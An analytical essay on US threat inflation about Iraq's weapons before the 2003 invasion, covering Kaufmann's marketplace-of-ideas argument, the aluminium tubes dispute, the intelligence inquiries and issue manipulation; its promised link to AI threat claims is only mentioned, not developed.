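# Threat inflation over Iraqi weapons, and whether its mechanisms recur in claims about AI threats

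## What did the United States claim about Iraq's weapons, and what was found?

In the study of international relations, threat inflation means making claims about a danger that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, or that rest on one-sided standards of evidence. The standard modern example is the United States government's case in 2002 and 2003 for invading Iraq. President George W. Bush and his senior officials told Americans that Iraq's dictator, Saddam Hussein, had chemical and biological weapons and would soon have nuclear ones. All three are usually called weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The officials proposed a preventive war, which is a war to stop a threat that may arise later rather than an imminent one. American troops invaded in March 2003, and the specialists who followed them found no stockpiles of these weapons and no working programme to make them.

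Much of the evidence against the claims was available before the invasion, so the episode is relevant to other warnings that the public cannot easily check, including current ones about artificial intelligence.

### Iraq's weapons before the war

Iraq had once had most of the weapons that officials later accused it of having. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, described this history in the key findings of its 2004 final report. Saddam credited chemical weapons with halting Iranian ground offensives during the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. The Soviet Union had supplied him with 819 Scud-B missiles. Just before the Gulf War of 1991, he authorised the use of biological weapons against Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces. Iraq later declared that it had held 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads containing biological agent.

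In September 2002 Bush claimed that inspectors had found Iraq six months away from a bomb at the end of the Gulf War. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, went back to the inspectors' reports and found that Iraq had been further away than that. A bomb needs a design, the industrial skill to build the device, and fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), which is the hardest part to get. Israel had closed off plutonium by bombing Iraq's unfinished reactor in 1981, and both of the methods that Iraq then tried for enriching uranium were in trouble. One used electromagnetic separators. Iraq had finished eight of the ninety it needed for its first plant, and those ran at about a fifth of the expected efficiency. The other used gas centrifuges, and Iraq had completed one of the 120 it needed for a pilot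 installation. Kaufmann estimates that Iraq might have managed a weapon by 1996, with luck.

The Gulf War ended that work. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council then kept a trade embargo in place and sent in inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for nuclear work, and a UN Special Commission for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. This policy of sanctions, inspections and military pressure, known as containment, aimed to limit Saddam without overthrowing him.

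Iraq deceived inspectors from the start, hiding its biological programme and at first trying to hide its nuclear one. But it also secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, appears to have done the same with its biological weapons over 1991 and 1992, and ordered its staff to erase the evidence of the biological programme. As a result, it could not prove that it had got rid of the weapons. The nuclear question was easier to settle because enrichment plants are large and do not move. By the time Iraq's obstruction of the other searches halted inspections in December 1998, the IAEA had reported finding no sign that Iraq kept any physical ability to make useful amounts of weapons-usable nuclear material.

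Iraq's biological weapons programme lasted longest. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq expanded its factory at Al Hakam from 1992 to 1994, abandoned the programme in late 1995, and lost the plant in 1996. Kaufmann, who wrote before the group's final report came out, thought that probably none of the programmes had operated above a planning level after 1991. That date looks about four years too early for biological weapons.

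### The campaign for war

On 11 September 2001, hijackers from the Islamist terrorist network al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Iraq had no known part in the attacks. Kaufmann, relying on books by insiders and reporters, writes that the administration became determined to remove Saddam in early 2001, before the attacks, but its public campaign began only in the summer of 2002.

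Vice President Dick Cheney opened the public case against Iraq on 26 August 2002, saying "there is no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction." In September Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld told senators that Iraq had amassed large hidden stockpiles of anthrax, botulinum toxin, VX, sarin and mustard gas, and possibly smallpox. In October the intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint written judgement on Iraq's weapons, and 77 senators and 296 representatives voted to authorise the use of force. Many of those legislators named the nuclear threat as a main reason. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November and found no banned weapons except some missiles whose range exceeded the UN limit. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, and the invasion followed in March.

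Kaufmann sorts what officials said over those months into four claims.

1. *Saddam could not be deterred.* Officials described a man who would attack Americans at almost any risk to himself, so that the prospect of overwhelming retaliation would not hold him back. The October estimate judged an unprovoked attack on the United States with such weapons unlikely. Since 1991, moreover, he had mostly backed down. He gave up part of northern Iraq, for instance, when keeping it would have meant fighting the United States and Britain.

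2. *He was working with al-Qaeda and had helped with the September 11 attacks.* Here officials leaned on a supposed meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and the hijacker Mohammed Atta. The story came from one informant whom Czech intelligence did not find credible, and the FBI and the CIA both rejected it. Powell added a link between Baghdad and the militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who had ties to an Islamist group in northern Iraq. That group operated outside Baghdad's control and existed in order to overthrow Saddam. Bush conceded in September 2003 that he had no evidence of Iraqi involvement in the attacks, and Powell withdrew the Zarqawi claims the following January.

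3. *He was close to having a nuclear weapon.* Cheney asserted that Iraq had "reconstituted" its programme and would have a bomb "fairly soon". In the same season the CIA put the time Iraq needed to make enough fissile material at four to eight years at the least, and the British government's published assessment held that Iraq could not do it at all while sanctions remained effective.

4. *He held chemical and biological weapons that he could use to devastating effect.* Powell gave figures to the Security Council: between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent, and at least seven mobile factories for biological agents.

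No search could directly settle the claim about deterrence, which concerned what Saddam Hussein would do, but the United States could now search for the weapons because it controlled the territory where they were supposed to be.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

Charles Duelfer recounts in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* that Rumsfeld and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the Iraq Survey Group, which worked from May 2003 to September 2004. David Kay led the group first, followed by Duelfer. Both were former UN weapons inspectors. Kay reported to Congress on 2 October 2003, after three months of work.

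In *Statement on the Interim Progress Report*, Kay (2003) told the committees that his teams had not yet found stocks of weapons. He was not ready to rule them out, because Iraq stored chemical shells unmarked among ordinary ones in some 130 ammunition depots, and about 120 of those remained unexamined. On nuclear weapons, he had found no significant steps since 1998 to build a bomb or make the material for one. He also listed many things that Iraq had concealed from the UN, including a vial of live botulinum bacteria in a scientist's home, designs for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 km against a UN limit of 150 km, and a network of laboratories inside the intelligence service with equipment "suitable for" research on chemical and biological weapons.

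Five days later, the White House press release *Global Message* (2003) led with the same laboratories, bacteria and missile designs as proof that Iraq had defied the Security Council. It now described the laboratories as "a clandestine network of biological laboratories." Kay had only called the equipment suitable, and had said his team was still working out how far the network was tied to weapons. The group's final report found no evidence that the scientists there were producing chemical or biological agents.

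Kay resigned in January 2004 and testified again on the 28th. "We were almost all wrong," he told the senators, and he included himself. He also pointed out that the French president and the German intelligence service had believed Iraq had the weapons, though neither government supported the war (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Efforts to Determine the Status of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004). He now thought it "highly unlikely" that Iraq had had large deployed stockpiles (The Washington Times, 2004). According to Time's *U.S. weapons inspector David Kay testifies before the Senate*, he still believed that invading had been right, given the continuing threat from Saddam.

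Two senators at that hearing drew opposite conclusions from the same testimony. John Warner, the Republican chairman, cited Saddam's intentions, research and missiles, and argued that the coalition had removed a "real and growing threat". Carl Levin, the senior Democrat, read out officials' prewar statements by date and argued that they had claimed to know Iraq had existing weapons, rather than speaking of programmes or intentions.

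Duelfer's final report for the Iraq Survey Group, dated 30 September 2004, almost completely refuted the US claims about Iraq's weapons. Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and the group found no sign of a concerted effort to restart it, although Warner had told the January hearing that such an effort was under way as late as 2001. The group saw no credible indication that Iraq had made chemical munitions after 1991, and no direct evidence of plans for a new biological programme after 1996. It found no smallpox. It could not account for everything, and up to 25 old biological bombs may have escaped destruction, though any agent left in them would probably have degraded by then. The group officially ended its search in January 2005.

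The group nevertheless judged that Saddam wanted to recreate the weapons once sanctions ended. He planned to start with ballistic missiles and battlefield chemical weapons and to develop a nuclear capability in stages. His main reason was Iran, not the United States. The group estimated that by 2003 Iraq could probably have produced mustard gas in quantity within three to six months of deciding to, and might have set up a rudimentary biological programme within a few weeks to a few months.

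The group's finding about Saddam's intent is less firm than its finding about stocks. It found no written plan and no staff of planners, and Saddam's lieutenants inferred the goal from their long acquaintance with him and his occasional remarks. One of them, his former science adviser, expected all the programmes to resume but "never heard Saddam say this explicitly", according to The Independent. The witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution, and the group noted that many of them blamed the dead or the absent. Duelfer described the evidence for a strategy of preserving the capability as extensive but "fragmentary and circumstantial", in a passage that the journalist Anne Penketh quoted when the report was released.

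Defenders of the war have still relied heavily on Saddam's wish to rearm. The Christian Science Monitor opinion article *No WMD, but Hussein's threat clear* argued from Duelfer's findings that the threat was real even if it was not imminent. The argument has some merit, because containment might not have lasted. By the group's count, Saddam had raised about $11 billion outside the channels that the UN allowed, and Duelfer told senators, as Salon (2004) reported, that the regime had been making headway against sanctions until September 11 changed its prospects. But Levin's objection still holds, because wanting to rearm later is different from having a stockpile. The group attributed Saddam's failure to resume chemical production to his desire to see sanctions lifted or his fear of attack if anyone discovered the weapons. Either reason means he was responding to pressure, which counts against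 the claim that nothing could deter him.

Saddam wanted the world to think he had more weapons than he did, according to PBS (2004), and American analysts had very few sources inside Iraq who could have told them otherwise. This helps to explain why so many governments misjudged Iraq's weapons.

### Why democracies were supposed to catch this

Kaufmann's broader subject is a theory that the Iraq debate seems to contradict. Political scientists, notably Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera, had argued that mature democracies are better protected than other states against foolish wars because they have a marketplace of ideas, in which open debate exposes and weeds out unfounded arguments, including arguments for war.

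The reasoning starts from the median voter, the person in the middle of the range of opinion, without whom no side has a majority. A small group may profit from a war while others, including the median voter, bear the burden in taxes and possibly in lives. The median voter therefore has a strong incentive to examine the case for war and to reject it if it serves only a narrow interest. Ordinary voters cannot inspect a foreign weapons plant, so they rely on the press to investigate official claims, independent experts to judge the technical ones, and an opposition party that stands to gain by exposing a weak case. If these institutions work, a government that exaggerates should expect to lose the argument. Kaufmann acknowledges that Snyder's own version is more modest, requiring only that democracies correct their errors quickly once experience reveals them.

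Iraq is the usual counterexample because the conditions looked favourable to the theory. The United States had a free press, a large community of weapons experts and an organised opposition. People inside and outside the government had the information needed to challenge nearly all of the claims. Even so, support for an invasion rose from about half of the public in August 2002 to 66 percent in March 2003. Kaufmann calls this "non-evaluation", Van Evera's term for a debate in which those in power ignore or suppress unwelcome assessments and keep attention on their own. The modest version of the theory also did poorly. In polls taken between February and April 2004, after Kay's testimony, 57 percent of Americans still believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the war began.

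The counterexample is stronger for some of the claims than for others. Before the war, officials had seen good evidence against the administration's claims about the nuclear programme and al-Qaeda. Chemical and biological weapons were harder to judge because they can be produced at small, mobile sites and Iraq had a record of lying about them. Many experts outside the administration thought in 2002 that Iraq might well have active programmes, and Kaufmann grants that nobody could have known the truth for certain. On these weapons, a working marketplace of ideas should have challenged officials' certainty, since it was reasonable at the time to suspect that some weapons remained.

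Kaufmann attributes the failure to five causes:

1. The administration changed the question from whether the United States could contain Iraq within its region to whether anything could deter Saddam from attacking Americans.
2. The White House controlled secret intelligence, and it released what helped its case and withheld what did not.
3. Presidents enjoy an authority in foreign policy that made official claims more credible than better-supported criticism.
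4. The press, independent experts and the opposition party did not do the testing that the theory assigns to them.
5. The shock of September 11 created an atmosphere of crisis in which people were less sceptical about threats and about proposed remedies.

The shock of September 11 was the only cause specific to that time. The others are part of the ordinary structure of American politics, so Kaufmann thought similar failures could happen again, though he cautioned that a single case can't show how often to expect them.

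## When is a threat claim inflated, and was Iraq deception or error?

Governments rarely know exactly what a hostile state has or intends, so careful officials often plan for more danger than the evidence proves. Kaufmann proposed four tests to distinguish this ordinary caution from threat inflation. A claim that meets any of them counts as inflated, and he thought the case against Iraq met all four.

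1. *The claim goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.* In September 2002 Richard Perle, who chaired a board of advisers to the Pentagon, told a House committee that Saddam was already making bomb material with gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it. The intelligence agencies were worried about Iraq too, but not to that extent. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the 2005 findings of a panel that Bush appointed under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, most agencies thought Iraq was only restoring its ability to enrich uranium and was unlikely to have a weapon before 2007.

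2. *The speaker takes the worst case on one question after another, although the questions have little to do with each other.* In September 2002 Cheney called the story of the Prague meeting "credible", months after the FBI and the CIA had rejected it. Whether a hijacker met an Iraqi officer there has no bearing on how soon Iraq could build a bomb, yet officials gave the most alarming answer to both questions. Disinterested analysts would probably have erred on the low side somewhere.

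3. *The speaker demands more of reassuring evidence than of alarming evidence.* A foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Iraq had agreed to buy 500 tons of uranium concentrate from Niger. Documents describing the deal reached the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA had still not checked whether they were genuine when Bush spoke of African uranium in his State of the Union address the following January. IAEA staff saw at once that they were forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. In the same months the CIA was dismissing Iraq's documented explanation for a purchase of aluminium tubes as a cover story.

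4. *The reasoning is circular.* Officials offered Saddam's hostile intentions as evidence that he had banned weapons, and then offered the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

### The aluminium tubes

The case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme rested mainly on those tubes. Whether they suited rockets or centrifuges was largely a technical question, and the commission concluded that the agencies knew the critical facts or could have found them.

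Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. In a gas centrifuge, uranium in gas form spins inside a narrow cylinder called a rotor. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so the gas has to pass through a long chain of them. The rotor needs a thin wall, enough width for a useful amount of gas to flow through, and enough strength and balance to survive tens of thousands of revolutions per minute.

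In December 2000, American intelligence agencies still judged that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards rebuilding its nuclear programme. Early in 2001 they learned that it planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, according to *Alluminium tubes*, a New York Times account. They then got samples from a shipment bound for Iraq.

The CIA judged that the aluminium tubes were most likely centrifuge rotors. The alloy, 7075-T6, was strong enough, and the tubes seemed far more expensive and more precisely made than an ordinary weapon would justify. CIA analysts also thought the dimensions resembled two old centrifuge designs, the Beams and the Zippe. Both were primitive next to the carbon-fibre prototype that German engineers had helped Iraq build before the Gulf War. But the analysts expected Iraq to build what it could, and aluminium rotors were the only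 kind it had made work without extensive foreign help.

The CIA had two further reasons for confidence. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had the government's specialists in conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets because their walls were too thick and their tolerances tighter than necessary. A contractor also spun one of the tubes at 60,000 revolutions per minute.

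**The rocket reading.** The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled for centrifuges. Nobody had enriched uranium with the Beams design beyond a pilot plant. The government's Oak Ridge laboratory found that the carbon-fibre prototype could do four to five times as much enrichment as a machine built from these tubes. Iraq would have needed to run 10,000 to 14,000 of the tube machines to make enough material for one bomb a year.

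The number of tubes Iraq sought was also evidence against the claim that they were meant for centrifuges. It was enough for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, more than any country trying to acquire a bomb had ever run. A large order made sense for artillery rockets, because an army uses them up.

The new tubes matched the casings of a rocket Iraq already had, the Nasser 81, which was a copy of an Italian air-to-ground rocket called the Medusa. They had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, and Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that it made the casings from the same alloy. Kaufmann adds that the tubes' coating suited rockets but not centrifuges. Their tolerances were tighter than rockets seemed to need but looser than Iraq had used for its own centrifuges. Energy's analysts pointed out that inexperienced engineers often specify too much precision when they copy someone else's design.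 The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy.

The WMD Commission judged that the Army's specialists had been completely wrong about the rockets. At least fourteen countries had made rockets from the same alloy. Energy had published the Nasser 81's dimensions in August 2001, yet the Army's two main rocket analysts said they did not know those dimensions. The question of whether the tubes could serve as rotors was closer, since every agency, including Energy, agreed that it was possible.

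The CIA treated this agreement about what was possible as support for its view of what was likely. In early September 2002, it refused one of its officers' suggestion to get the specifications of the Medusa, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Army analysts described Iraq's explanation as "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA took a similar view. From then on, they treated evidence that the tubes were for rockets as evidence of deception, and the commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become impossible to disprove.

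Energy's position was also inconsistent. It rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, relying partly on the Niger reports, which no other agency gave much weight. Its analyst at the drafting meeting denied that anyone had pressed the department to agree, but he also told the commission that Energy "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting." Energy's agreement left the State Department's bureau as the only dissenter on the main nuclear judgement.

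According to the commission, the IAEA agreed with the Department of Energy that the tubes could be used in centrifuges but were not directly suited to them. On 14 February 2003, the agency was still investigating whether Iraq had wanted them for centrifuges and had asked Iraq to explain the tolerances. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except copying rockets.

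The Iraq Survey Group later reached the same conclusion, although it could not explain everything. Iraq had used less precise tubes before, and accepted some again just before the war. The group attributed the tighter specifications to frightened engineers hoping to fix the rockets' inaccuracy and satisfy a demanding superior. The coating was probably meant to prevent corrosion, which had caused misfires in badly stored tubes. Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, a better size for centrifuges, and was using them to help make rockets.

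### What officials told the public about the tubes

On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told CNN that Iraq's aluminum tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs, centrifuge programs". Cheney made the same case on television that day. Bush made the claim in two major speeches, according to Democracy Now! (2003). Powell repeated it at the Security Council on 7 March 2003, after ElBaradei had rejected it. David Albright, a physicist who has long studied Iraq's nuclear work, recalled in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003) that officials had widely described the tubes as key centrifuge components.

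Rice's statement fails the plausibility test because of the word "only". Even the CIA granted that the tubes could be used for rockets, though it thought this highly unlikely, and the Army's analysts said they could not completely rule out that use. According to the commission, the CIA also told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed. Rice may have sincerely believed the CIA's reading, but no agency had given her grounds to say the tubes had only one real use.

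Critics have called this deliberate deception. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, accused the administration of having "knowingly disregarded" scientific analysis that contradicted its case. The evidence about the tubes does not support so strong an accusation, since the scientists disagreed with one another and the CIA agreed with the administration.

### Did the officials deceive, or did the agencies err?

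Kaufmann argues that top officials knew which policy they wanted and chose intelligence for its political usefulness, and he denies that the errors came from mistakes by the agencies. His best evidence is a May 2003 remark by Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction as "the one issue that everyone could agree on". The timing also supports him. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, points out that Cheney had declared that Iraq had the weapons before the agencies finished the October estimate, and that Congress, not the administration, had asked for the estimate. The administration had not been waiting for it to make up its mind.

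Two official inquiries blamed the agencies instead. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the estimate's main judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. According to Kerr's account of the report, intelligence officials shared a "collective presumption" that Iraq had banned weapons, which led them to read ambiguous evidence as proof and to play down evidence against it. The committee found no evidence that officials had tried to pressure analysts to change their judgements. The WMD Commission agreed the next year, after questioning the analysts in detail. All of them said that political pressure had never changed what they wrote.

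The commission's evidence also contradicts Kaufmann on two points. He wrote that CIA analysts had already rejected the claim that the tubes were for centrifuges when officials made it public, but the CIA was the claim's main supporter. He also wrote that the CIA had told the White House in February 2002 that the Niger documents were forgeries, but the commission found that the agency did not examine them until 2003. Both corrections make the officials look more sincere. They also undermine Kaufmann's claim that the agencies were not at fault, particularly as the CIA formed its view of the tubes well before the administration began its public campaign.

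But the inquiries addressed a different question from Kaufmann's. Bush had asked the commission to explain how the agencies could have been so wrong. In *Technical Difficulties* (2004), Michael Levi distinguished the CIA's poor handling of uncertainty from the administration's alleged exaggeration, and noted that the Senate report dealt only with the CIA. An official can exaggerate an analyst's honest mistake, so officials cleared of bullying analysts may still have misused their findings.

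People also disagree about what counts as pressure. Three Democrats on the Senate committee argued that officials had pressed analysts by announcing conclusions before the estimate existed and by repeatedly telling them to revise their work. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, in an essay for FPRI, a foreign policy institute, calls this indirect politicisation. Officials signal which answers are welcome, for example by asking the same question repeatedly, whereas direct politicisation means bullying analysts into a conclusion.

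Rovner argues that the assessments hardened in the summer of 2002, when officials began to press the agencies to join a policy consensus. Analysts still recorded doubts in internal documents, but those doubts began to disappear from the papers written for policymakers. Once the agencies had published definite judgements, they were reluctant to revisit them, and the inspectors' failure to find weapons that winter had no apparent effect on the analysis. He quotes a CIA official who tried to follow up contrary information from Iraq's foreign minister and was told that the issue was no longer intelligence but "regime change".

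The commission itself gathered some evidence for this view. Analysts in the CIA's weapons centre described managers who rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that did not. After the war, two analysts pressed the agency to correct its assessments of biological and chemical weapons, and both said they had to leave the centre. The National Intelligence Officer for the Near East, who oversaw the agencies' joint work on the region, spoke of a "zeitgeist" created by the growing belief that war was coming. But he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion with the intelligence they had.

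Paul Pillar held that post from 2000 to 2005. After leaving the government, he argued publicly that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that analysts knew which conclusions it favored. According to The National Interest's *Deception and the Iraq War*, he also believes that presidents can use propaganda to win public support for wars like the one in Iraq.

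The evidence for indirect politicisation is suggestive but hard to distinguish from evidence of ordinary conformity. In a 2004 survey, 17 percent of analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 percent of CIA analysts overall. The centre was therefore not unusually bad by this measure. Rovner's account of the summer of 2002 fits the loss of caveats better than the origin of the mistakes. The agencies had begun to raise their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, under President Clinton, mainly because of a single Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, who turned out to have made up his story.

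In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that it was reasonable to conclude that Saddam had banned weapons. Saddam had used chemical weapons before, had hidden his programmes from inspectors, and was putting up with sanctions that he might have escaped by showing he had disarmed. Jervis thought the analysts were wrong and far too confident, but that better methods would have made them less certain without reversing their conclusion.

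The commission partly agreed. It called the starting hypothesis reasonable but blamed the agencies for letting it become a presumption and then requiring proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Jervis's defence works well for chemical and biological weapons, where Saddam's conduct was much of the evidence, but not for the tubes, because anyone who compared them with the Nasser 81 could have seen they were the same size.

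### What the Senate found in 2008

In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee examined what officials had said in its report *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated*. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee compared the statements with hundreds of finished intelligence documents from before 19 March 2003 and did not base its conclusions on what investigators learned after the war. This was a fair test of honesty because it held officials only to what their agencies had told them at the time.

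The committee found that the intelligence supported many of the administration's general statements about Iraq's weapons. On the nuclear programme, officials could cite the majority view in the October estimate, though the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy clearly dissented. The statements about al-Qaeda had much less support. A summary by Senate Democrats in the Democratic Caucus's Senate Journal says that the intelligence did not wholly substantiate them, and Time reported the accusation that officials had "falsely linked Iraq and al-Qaeda as a single threat."

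The committee approved the report by ten votes to five. Its Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, presented it as proof that the administration had repeatedly misrepresented the intelligence, according to the Democratic Caucus's Senate Journal (*Senate Intelligence Committee Unveils Final Phase II Reports On Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, 2008). That is too strong as a general verdict on the weapons claims. The agencies supplied much of the exaggeration, and officials added to it by leaving out the dissents and, as with Rice's "only", by going beyond even the majority view. On al-Qaeda, Cheney's use of the Prague story looks much more like deception, or at least indifference to whether the claim was true.

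The historian Melvyn Leffler gives the most sympathetic account of what the officials believed. In *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), which relies heavily on interviews with participants in the decision, he argues that Bush and his advisers acted out of fear of another attack, confidence in American power and considerable hubris. He also argues that Bush had not settled on an invasion when the pressure on Iraq began to build. Critics replied that Leffler trusted his interviewees too much, since people defending a failed war would prefer to remember their motive as fear rather than ambition.

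Even if Leffler is right about the fear, that does not settle the argument with Kaufmann. A frightened person can also decide too early and then look for evidence to support the decision. Fear may even make this more likely, because each alarming report seems to confirm what they already believe.

### Can a sincere claim be inflated?

None of the four tests mentions intent. Kaufmann says his definition is essentially the same as Jack Snyder's, which covers assertions that would lose credibility under rigorous, disinterested and public evaluation. Snyder's definition does not depend on the speaker's state of mind either. Kaufmann also argues that the administration inflated the threat deliberately, but that claim needs separate evidence.

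The political theorist Corey Robin describes how officials can inflate a threat without lying. In *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War* (2013), he argues that they often admitted to reasoning from the worst case. When a television interviewer asked Bush after the invasion about the difference between having weapons and possibly acquiring them, Bush replied, "So what's the difference?" Robin traces this reasoning to the old principle of statecraft that the graver the danger, the less proof a government needs before acting.

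Readers who replied to Robin objected that officials had claimed to know that Iraq had the weapons, rather than presenting them as a possibility. One reader added that a speaker can deceive without saying anything false, by choosing words that listeners will naturally take to mean more than they literally say. I think both objections are right about some of the officials' statements. Robin's principle justifies a government in preparing for an unlikely but very grave danger, but not in misleading the public by saying the danger is certain.

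If we suppose that every official was sincere, the tests hold up as follows.

- *Plausibility* survives completely. Rice's claim about the tubes went beyond what any agency had concluded, whatever she believed. The test does need a body of disinterested experts, though, and their view can be wrong. Many of them thought in 2002 that Iraq might have chemical weapons, so a speaker who said only that would have passed the test and still been mistaken.
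- *Double standards* survives too. People apply them without noticing, and the commission found them among analysts who genuinely believed their conclusions. The agencies treated a price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign that Iraq had an unusually important purpose, for instance, although an American manufacturer quoted Energy $19.27 for a less precise version.
- *Circular reasoning* survives because it is a fault in the argument. The belief that Iraq's denials proved its guilt was no better supported for being sincere.
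- *Repeated worst cases* survives only in a weaker form. Kaufmann relied on the idea that disinterested analysts would not keep erring in the same direction, but they might if they shared one mistaken assumption. The agencies overestimated Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological programmes for largely that reason. The pattern is still a good reason to look for bias, but it cannot show whether the bias was deliberate.

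The tests are therefore much better at identifying inflated claims than at identifying liars. To argue that officials intended to deceive, Kaufmann needed evidence like Wolfowitz's remark or Cheney's continued use of a story the CIA had rejected.

Powell's figure of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent was inflated, possibly without anyone lying. It was in the October estimate, so Powell did not invent it. But no earlier estimate had gone above 100 tons, and according to FPRI, the agencies had no new information when they raised the limit to 500. They took the number from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War.

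## How did the question change from containing Iraq to preventing an attack, and did that change minds?

During the 1990s most American officials and experts saw Iraq as a danger to its neighbours, and most believed containment was keeping that danger in check. Kaufmann argues that the administration never won the argument about containment. Instead, he says, officials shifted the public debate to whether Saddam would attack Americans at home, and on that question most of the public agreed with them. He calls this issue manipulation, the first of his five causes.

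### How a minority can win by changing the question

The median-voter argument depends on voters differing on a single scale, such as their willingness to go to war. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that voting is less orderly when people choose among three or more options and care about more than one thing.

Three hypothetical voters show the problem. Anna prefers sanctions to air strikes and air strikes to invasion. Ben prefers air strikes to invasion and invasion to sanctions. Carl prefers invasion to sanctions and ranks air strikes last because he thinks they would provoke Saddam without removing him. Two of the three prefer sanctions to air strikes, two prefer air strikes to invasion, and two prefer invasion to sanctions. No option beats both of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining such rankings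 can always avoid this kind of trouble without giving up some modest requirement, such as that no single person should dictate the outcome.

The political scientist William Riker argued that politicians who keep losing should stop trying to change people's minds on the old issue, where views have settled, and raise another one that divides the majority. The other issue need not be new, as long as people have thought little about it and could come to think it important.

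Suppose that 100 voters are debating the danger Iraq poses to its region, and 60 favour containment while 40 favour war. War supporters then persuade everyone to debate the danger of a direct attack on the United States instead. Thirty of the 60 now think containment is too risky and switch to supporting war. Five of the 40 stop supporting war, perhaps because they wanted it for oil or for Israel and don't believe in the new danger. War now has 65 votes and containment has 35.

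The 30 voters who moved still believe that containment protects Iraq's neighbours. They have only decided that another question matters more, which is why, as Kaufmann points out, the tactic can work even on people who see what is happening. The leaders of the containment side have no good reply, because endorsing war to win those voters back would lose them the 30 who stayed.

Arrow's theorem plays no direct part in this example, because there are only two options and majority rule works well enough with two. Riker's point about attention explains the result, so Kaufmann gives Arrow a little too much credit by calling the tactic "Arrovian issue manipulation".

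Riker's own example was slavery. Between 1800 and 1856, the parties that represented American commerce and industry won two of fifteen presidential elections, because farming interests outnumbered theirs. Then slavery replaced economic policy as the main issue in national politics and split the Democrats into northern and southern wings. The Republicans won in 1860, dominated national politics for most of the next seventy years, and passed a pro-business programme that may never have had majority support.

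Slavery was also a more serious matter than the tariff, and the abolitionists and Protestant churches that helped force it into politics were right to do so. Changing the question is therefore not dishonest in itself. The objection in the Iraq debate is that the new question depended on claims about Saddam that the evidence did not support.

### Bringing the danger home

In 2000, before she joined the administration, Rice wrote that any weapons of mass destruction Iraq acquired would be "unusable" because using them would bring "national obliteration". Powell said in February 2001 that he was confident Iraq could be contained. Rumsfeld, Wolfowitz, Perle and fifteen others had told President Clinton in a 1998 letter that containment would fail and destabilise the Middle East. But according to Kaufmann, the most that opponents of containment could get was $97 million from Congress for an exile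 group.

The 2002 campaign hardly mentioned the regional balance of power. In September Bush warned the UN that the world might not be certain Saddam had a nuclear weapon until he used one. Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that leaving him with such weapons for even a few more months was not an option "in a post–September 11th world."

Officials also mentioned Iraq and the hijackings together without explicitly claiming that Iraq was responsible. In his 2003 State of the Union address, Bush asked Americans to imagine the nineteen hijackers with other weapons, "this time armed by Saddam Hussein." Wolfowitz said the same month that Iraq's weapons and the terrorist networks were "not two separate threats." Neither man accused Iraq of carrying out the attacks, but few people listen to speeches closely enough to notice.

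Kaufmann thinks the new question helped the administration in three ways. It won over people who had supported containment only because they thought the danger was regional. It lowered the standard of proof for the weapons claims, since listeners who believed that Saddam meant to kill Americans would more easily believe that he was building weapons to do it. And it made war look like retaliation to anyone who thought he had helped the hijackers.

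Few Americans had firm views about Iraq, unlike abortion, and a politician who doubted Saddam's hostility risked looking soft on national security. Kaufmann suggests that, for these reasons, Saddam's intentions were debated much less than his weapons.

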